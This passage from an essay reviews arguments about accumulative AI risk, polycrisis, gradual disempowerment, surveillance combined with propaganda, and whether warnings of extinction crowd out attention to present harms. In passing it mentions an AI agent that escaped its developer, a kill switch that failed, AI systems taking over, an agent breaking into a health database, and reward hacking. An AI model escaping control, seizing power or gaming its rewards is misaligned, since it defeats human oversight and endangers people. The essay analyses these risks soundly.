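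She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes have made reasonable public debate almost impossible, criminals hack smart mirrors and refrigerators to steal people's identities, and democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder for them to cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

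The argument depends most on the assumption that each shock leaves society less able to cope with the next. Shocks can also make society more resilient, as when engineers strengthen a power grid after a blackout. OpenAI detected its escaped agent in September 2026 much faster than it had traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own systems, although its kill switch then failed. The hypothesis would look weaker if recovery from AI-related shocks became steadily quicker and cheaper, and stronger if each shock took longer to repair than the last.

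Her scenario also doesn't illustrate the hypothesis as well as it seems to. In theory, a modest disturbance could topple a society that is fragile enough. But the disturbance in her scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted global economies and supply chains. That explains why a collapse could spread around the world, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The pandemic is a poor example of permanent damage because most economies recovered within a few years.

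### Harms that worsen one another

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, looks more closely at how harms interact. He assumes that no single country or company dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. He claims that AI will cause several different harms, that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total could destroy humanity's long-term potential.

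To see how the second claim could be true, suppose criminals use AI to shut down a hospital's computers. In a quiet month, other hospitals take its patients, but during an epidemic they have no free beds, so the same attack kills more people.

Bales describes four ways in which AI could similarly weaken a society's ability to respond.

- Unemployment and inequality could leave many people with no loyalty to the existing order, and cause unrest that weakens the state.
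- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and then have less reason to use their influence to fix anything.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

From there he sees three routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain so much power that nobody can take it back. Competition could also push governments and companies to hand most decisions to AI systems, which might pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of people's wellbeing. Finally, AI systems could deliberately take over. They would not have to be as capable to do this if society had already given them much of its power and was too divided to stop them.

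These routes seem to conflict, since unrest and exhaustion weaken governments while a permanent dictatorship needs a strong one. Bales suggests that one could lead to the other if a weak state falls to a coup and the new rulers then use AI to strengthen their control.

The most important assumption is that harmful interactions outweigh helpful ones. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation, which would also reduce other harms. He leaves such cases aside to explore how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA studies possible failures before a launch. That is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

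Some evidence already suggests that a polycrisis is less likely. The scandal over Grok's sexual images led the European Union to ban a class of AI systems within a year. If scandals regularly produced rules that worked, and if those rules also limited other harms, a polycrisis would look much less likely. The ban has not yet proved effective, because most of the popular undressing sites were still accessible on its first day.

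### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the third argument, that people could lose their influence without a collapse or an emergency, while the economy grows and every AI system does what its owner asks.

They think voting and choosing what to buy are part of why institutions serve people, but that a less visible reason matters more, because institutions can't function without people. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. About 60% of American economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Similarly, a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

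If AI does people's work more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to serve ordinary people. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't. Wages fall as a share of the economy, so businesses gain less by catering to ordinary households. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI companies has less need of its citizens' cooperation. AI companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and on winning over the public, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the trend.

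The authors describe two possible endings. In the milder one, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments but have almost no say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford the basics. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to unmet needs, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, by ensuring that people can still afford to live.

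This argument depends on the assumption that people have influence mainly because others need them. Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, because few employers need their labour but politicians still court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote in countries that depend on younger people's work, so the political system still has to satisfy people in general. Oil-rich countries are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing work much. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway has remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, which suggests that countries may be able to protect people's influence if they act before their governments gain this kind of income.

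The argument would look weaker if AI spread through the economy while labour's share of income stayed near 60%, or if that share fell sharply somewhere and the government remained as responsive to voters as before. So far, the measured effect on jobs is limited to young workers in some occupations, and its cause is disputed.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that the process could begin before AI replaces anyone. People who work with AI may first outcompete those who work without it. If the people who succeed are those who let AI make the decisions, important work could come to reflect values that nobody chose.

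### A government that watches and persuades

Of these harms, surveillance and propaganda most clearly strengthen each other. Suppose a bridge collapses in a country of a million adults, and the elected government wants to hide that it ignored its engineers' warnings.

The government first uses AI to read public posts and recognise faces at the early protests. Officials learn who is angry, about what, and whom they listen to. In the persuasion experiments, personal data barely made messages more persuasive, but it could still help the government decide whom to contact and when. Later posts show which messages worked.

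Thousands of invented citizens then spread propaganda claiming that foreign saboteurs destroyed the bridge and that cameras keep everyone safe. People who believe this are less likely to object to more cameras, and when police arrest a protest leader, some of the public believe the leader is a saboteur.

People also say less when they know the government is watching. Kasirzadeh cites research in which people censored themselves because they thought they might be observed, whether or not they were. This self-censorship helps propagandists by leaving fewer rival messages to weaken their propaganda.

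The table uses invented numbers to show how large this effect could be. In this example, 400,000 adults oppose the government and 600,000 support it, and one in ten of each group posts about politics. Three-quarters of the critics who post stop because they fear surveillance. The propagandists run 30,000 fake accounts.

| What the government uses | Critical accounts | Supportive accounts, real and fake | Share that are critical |
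|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40,000 | 60,000 | 40% |
| Propaganda only | 40,000 | 90,000 | 31% |
| Surveillance only | 10,000 | 60,000 | 14% |
| Both | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |

Nobody in this example has changed their mind, yet someone who reads the posts would think the opposition had shrunk from 40% of the country to 10%. Without surveillance, the government would need 300,000 fake accounts to create the same impression. Critics who believe they are almost alone may give up, which would make the next protest smaller.

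People who keep resisting surveillance give the government a reason to watch people more closely. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which surveillance provokes resistance, resistance brings more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken. Bales adds that disinformation makes it harder for those institutions to intervene.

Courts have the best chance of breaking the cycle early. A judge could require a warrant for face searches, order the police to delete their database, or release the protest leader for lack of evidence. These rulings work only while the government obeys its judges, so an early ruling may help more than a better one made years later.

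Rivals can break it too. An opposition party could publish the engineers' warnings, a minister who wants the top job could leak them, and broadcasters abroad could report them where the government can't arrest anyone. Companies can also refuse to supply the tools, although a government can often use open models instead.

Citizens under surveillance may still discover that many others share their discontent. In 1989, East Germany had some 16 million people, and its secret police had about 90,000 staff and even more informants. That October, around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway, and the security forces held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. People had hidden their discontent out of fear, but fear no longer deterred them once they saw in the street how many others were unhappy.

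Repression also makes the government's own information worse. If critics censor themselves, their posts no longer show what they think, so officials may aim propaganda at the wrong people or fail to see a revolt coming.

AI could weaken some of these checks. The East German state needed informants to watch people, and it needed soldiers willing to shoot. In Leipzig, it could not be sure the soldiers would. Software can already replace many of the informants. If autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, the government would no longer need their consent, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

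Even if nothing broke the cycle, human rulers would still be in charge, and people in other countries could remain free. The country's own citizens would suffer a disaster, but it would become an existential catastrophe only if such governments spread to most of the world and lasted indefinitely. AI might help them last. Many dictatorships have ended after a ruler died or his security forces changed sides, and AI might make such endings less likely. How these governments would spread to nearly every country is much less clear.

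### Would societies adapt?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) says these arguments leave out too much of how societies behave. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for including feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back. The result, he writes, is "a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition".

People also respond to what they expect. In a bank run, customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs may strike or vote for restrictions before it does. Jedlička therefore expects the path of AI to branch, stall and sometimes reverse.

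He is right that both papers say more about decline than about resistance, but "none" is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries between shocks, and her account of surveillance includes citizens who fight back. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that the usual defences depend on one another. For example, voters might use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing them can use those profits to influence the state.

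A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people will be needed less and less, past victories by workers and protesters are weaker evidence about the future than they seem. But this also means people can still resist effectively today, while employers and governments depend on them. The researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

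Jedlička also does not think that adaptation will be peaceful. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by people's expectation that extremely advanced AI is coming, which could happen even if such AI never arrives. Resistance might keep people from gradually becoming powerless but still cause serious conflict.

### Could any harm be called existential?

Another objection is that each step in the causal chain may not lead to the next. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the attack must cause a market crash, the crash must cause unrest, governments must fail to cooperate, wars must follow, and recovery must be impossible. If each of those five steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance that an attack would lead to all five would be about 3%. But many other sequences could lead to the same outcome, so the total risk could be higher than the risk from any one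 of them.

Kasirzadeh responds to a related complaint that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful for prediction. She argues that the complexity is real and a simpler model would miss it, and she proposes monitoring and computer simulations to find the thresholds. That is a good reason to do the research, but the thresholds are only assumed until someone does it.

Loose causal links also make it possible to call almost any problem existential. For example, potholes delay ambulances, delayed ambulances reduce trust in the government, and distrust makes a country harder to govern in a crisis. Kasirzadeh says not every social risk has existential implications, and she includes only those that could seriously affect whole systems, but she leaves open how to set that threshold. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve further study, not that it is likely.

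A stricter test is how much the chance of permanent disaster would fall if the harm disappeared. Preventing governments from combining mass surveillance with covert propaganda might lower it noticeably, because that combination weakens the courts, elections and public debate that people use to correct other mistakes. A fraud that costs billions but leaves those institutions intact is a serious crime and probably not an existential risk.

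## Does attention to extinction crowd out the other harms?

Some critics think warnings of extinction, true or not, do damage by drawing attention away from people AI is already harming. Experiments on the public don't support this, because people who read about extinction kept worrying about present harms. Lawmakers, funders and editors may behave differently because their time and money are limited, but there is little evidence about them. The two sets of concerns clearly conflict over a few remedies, such as restrictions on who may build or publish powerful models.

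### The charge

Researchers at the DAIR Institute have made this charge since 2023. When the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that May, the institute's Dylan Baker called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. An executive who warns that his product could end the world is also advertising its power. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were bluffing, essentially shouting "hold me back!"

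A hypothetical danger is also less of a problem for a company than an actual one. A man whom police jailed after a false face match can sue, but nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Goodman (2026) reports that Timnit Gebru, founder of the DAIR Institute, accuses AI companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture". She means that they want new rules that suit them, when governments could hold them liable under existing laws.

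Attention is scarce too. If a parliamentary committee has one afternoon to discuss AI and spends it asking the heads of two laboratories about superintelligence, it won't hear from the jailed man, or from a worker who labelled violent text for less than $2 an hour. In a CNN interview described in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru said that talk of autonomous machines and rivalry between countries draws attention away from discrimination and concentrated corporate power. She also worries that officials who treat AI purely as a security matter may take decisions about it out of public debate. The AI Now Institute has made much the same complaint.

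Some of the people least likely to be heard live in poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that misinformation was already a serious problem in Kenya before language models, and asks whose livelihoods people have in mind when they call extinction the most important risk.

### Would a slowdown help the leaders?

A new version of the charge appeared in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards, and international cooperation, including with China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him.

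Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, asked whether large companies that call for government intervention are trying to stifle competition. Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?* quotes him and adds that new rules could raise barriers for start-ups and leave countries such as India dependent on foreign systems.

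The AI researcher Sara Hooker doesn't consider extinction a credible risk, and she thinks a slowdown agreed among a few large companies would let them dictate the pace for everyone else. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she objects to anyone who calls for a halt but expects to be exempt as the only responsible developer. She also thinks a slowdown would be largely cosmetic, because people already have very capable models.

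Amodei's plan may also be an attempt to prevent binding laws. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks who would choose the evaluators, and whether a body run by AI companies should make decisions that affect all of humanity.

These are good reasons not to let AI companies police themselves, but they are less relevant to whether progress should slow. A government could impose the same limits on Anthropic as on its rivals, which would address much of Karpf's worry. Hooker's worry would remain, because the leaders could keep selling models that latecomers weren't allowed to match.

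### Do the people who warn stand to gain?

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that the executives who now warn of this risk did so before they had AI companies to promote.

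Others have acted against their employers' apparent interests. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic when he issued his warning. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that more than 1,000 staff at the major AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for a mechanism to slow development.

This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products. It is a weaker answer to Gebru, because a sincere warning can still help the company that gives it. An executive may fear extinction and also prefer rules that his firm can easily meet. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) takes roughly this position, that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool the public and AI may kill people anyway.

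*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the critics' argument that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then leads people to neglect present harms. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the talk of extinction, since it attracted money and the resulting rush made people more worried. Even if fear did attract investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone neglected present harms as a result. Companies also have reasons to care about harms that could damage their brands.

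*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that concern about one danger can add to concern about another. Someone who learns that a company lost track of its AI agents has more reason to doubt that it can keep her medical questions private. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety similarly told PopSci in 2023 that it would be reckless to focus only on present harms or to ignore them.

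### What extinction headlines do to readers

If people had a fixed amount of concern, reading about extinction should make them care less about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

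The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the writing quality would be similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

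The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

One result fits the claim that attention to extinction distracts from other harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. In the third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply that any true fall in that experiment was probably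 no larger than about 0.2 points. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least right after someone reads the news.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that concern about AI rose when the messages described nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damaged mental health. They argued that warnings of extinction had failed to produce lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Coxon's post has since spread widely, so extinction may now hold the public's attention better than it did.

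### Lawmakers and funders

The experiments can't show what happens in institutions. A participant can rate every harm ten out of ten, but a funder who gives a million pounds to research on superintelligence can't give the same million to research on wrongful arrests. Reading five headlines is also different from being lobbied for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

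The evidence about governments is anecdotal and mixed. Gebru thinks politicians act on companies' press releases instead of consulting experts, and that the time between a technical announcement and a new bill keeps shrinking, which leads to badly drafted laws (MDZ's *el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo* gives Senator Bernie Sanders's bills as her example). But a committee of Britain's House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe. And within a year of the Grok scandal, the European Union banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

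The American government has not based its priorities on warnings of extinction either. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the Trump administration rejected a slowdown (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The questions differed between polls, and people may want a slowdown because of jobs or privacy rather than extinction.

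### What newspapers cover

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted news articles that describe harms from AI. The sample was 31,252 English-language articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found descriptions of harm in 12,385 of them and sorted the harms into the seven domains of the *AI Risk Repository*. An article could fall into several domains.

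Economic, social and environmental harms were the most common subject in the United States (37.3% of articles that described a harm) and South Africa (44.6%). British and Australian newspapers wrote slightly more about malicious uses such as disinformation and cyberattacks. The share of articles that covered discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel.

The researchers didn't count extinction separately. Most stories about it would fall under AI system safety, a domain that also includes ordinary failures and weak safeguards. That domain appeared in 20% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the highest shares of the six countries. Even if all of those articles had mentioned extinction, about four in five articles in each of the two countries would not have.

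Privacy was the second least covered domain, so newspapers gave little space to one present harm. Attention to extinction probably wasn't the reason, because newspapers wrote far more about the economy and misuse.

American outlets also disagreed about what the harms were. Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination in 36.1% of their articles, against 24.9% for left-leaning ones, but many of the right-leaning stories were about AI systems the outlets considered biased against conservatives. On safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about safeguards that users could easily break. A reader's idea of AI's dangers may therefore depend more on politics than on competition for attention between present and future harms.

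The sample includes only free articles, and it ends almost two years before Coxon's resignation. It also can't show whether one subject displaced another. To test that, researchers could compare the number of stories about discrimination and privacy in the weeks before and after 8 September 2026, when his warning spread.

### Two research fields that rarely meet

Academic research on AI's harms has a similar divide. AI ethics is mostly about bias, fairness and harm to people affected by existing systems, while AI safety is mostly about the technical failures and dangerous abilities of advanced ones. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Kasirzadeh also proposed the accumulative hypothesis, which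 connects the two kinds of risk.

The researchers had a language model score each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field's arguments and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The model placed 95.4% of the papers in a group they called "disengagement". Of the remaining 163, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without really connecting them, 59 looked for common ground, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to make such attacks.

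The researchers checked 272 of the model's classifications. Their agreement with the model was only moderate until they read its reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the exact split among the 163 papers is uncertain. The main finding is more certain, because 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

Papers that did engage with the other field seldom rejected its concerns outright. Across 1,254 passages or themes that a second model coded, papers endorsed a risk or remedy 71% of the time, accepted it with conditions 26% of the time, and contested it only 1.4% of the time. Researchers in both fields doubt that current tests measure what they are meant to measure. An ethics paper might object that a benchmark can't show how a chatbot affects people, while a safety paper might object that a supposed lie detector for models responds to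 the word "not" instead of to falsehood. Both fields are also interested in outside audits, though ethics papers that look for common ground rarely take up the safety papers' proposals for them.

This suggests that researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other, which is different from one field crowding out the other. The fields may still compete for grants and staff, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding.

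### Where the remedies overlap and conflict

| Remedy | Main risks it addresses | A law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection enforcement | Privacy violations | The European Union's GDPR |
| Labelling of synthetic media | Propaganda, fraud and fake images | China's labelling rules, since September 2025 |
| Incident reporting | Unauthorised actions and loss of control | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, since January 2026 |
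| Independent audits | Discrimination; also loss of control, if auditors can examine unreleased models | New York City's law on automated hiring tools, enforced since July 2023 |
| Limits on training | Loss of control and extinction | No general cap; the EU's AI Act adds duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations |

Data protection and labelling rules mainly address present harms, but they don't hinder work on preventing extinction and may sometimes help it. Laboratories kept training more powerful models after the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, but that same month Italy's privacy regulator briefly blocked ChatGPT under data protection law. This shows that a regulator with legal powers can stop an AI company from offering a product. Labelling rules are easier to evade, because a propagandist who runs their own model can leave the labels out.

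Incident reports and audits can serve both agendas. California's law covers only severe incidents involving the most advanced models, but the GDPR already requires companies to report many leaks of personal data. A single report about an agent that broke into a health database could help a privacy regulator find the affected patients and help a safety researcher learn how the agent got out. Auditors who examine a company's training records could look for both discrimination and reward hacking, if they have the access and the skills.

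The agendas conflict most over limits on training. A strict cap might delay superintelligence, but it could also protect the few companies that already have the best models, and concentrated power is one of the DAIR Institute's main complaints. Publishing models for anyone to download makes people less dependent on those companies, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this reflects the central disagreement between the fields, over how much centralised control of AI is justified.

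Technical safeguards can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic text made models more biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a model both private and resistant to attack is harder than achieving either alone. An engineer who follows only one field's research could therefore unknowingly worsen a problem that the other field studies.
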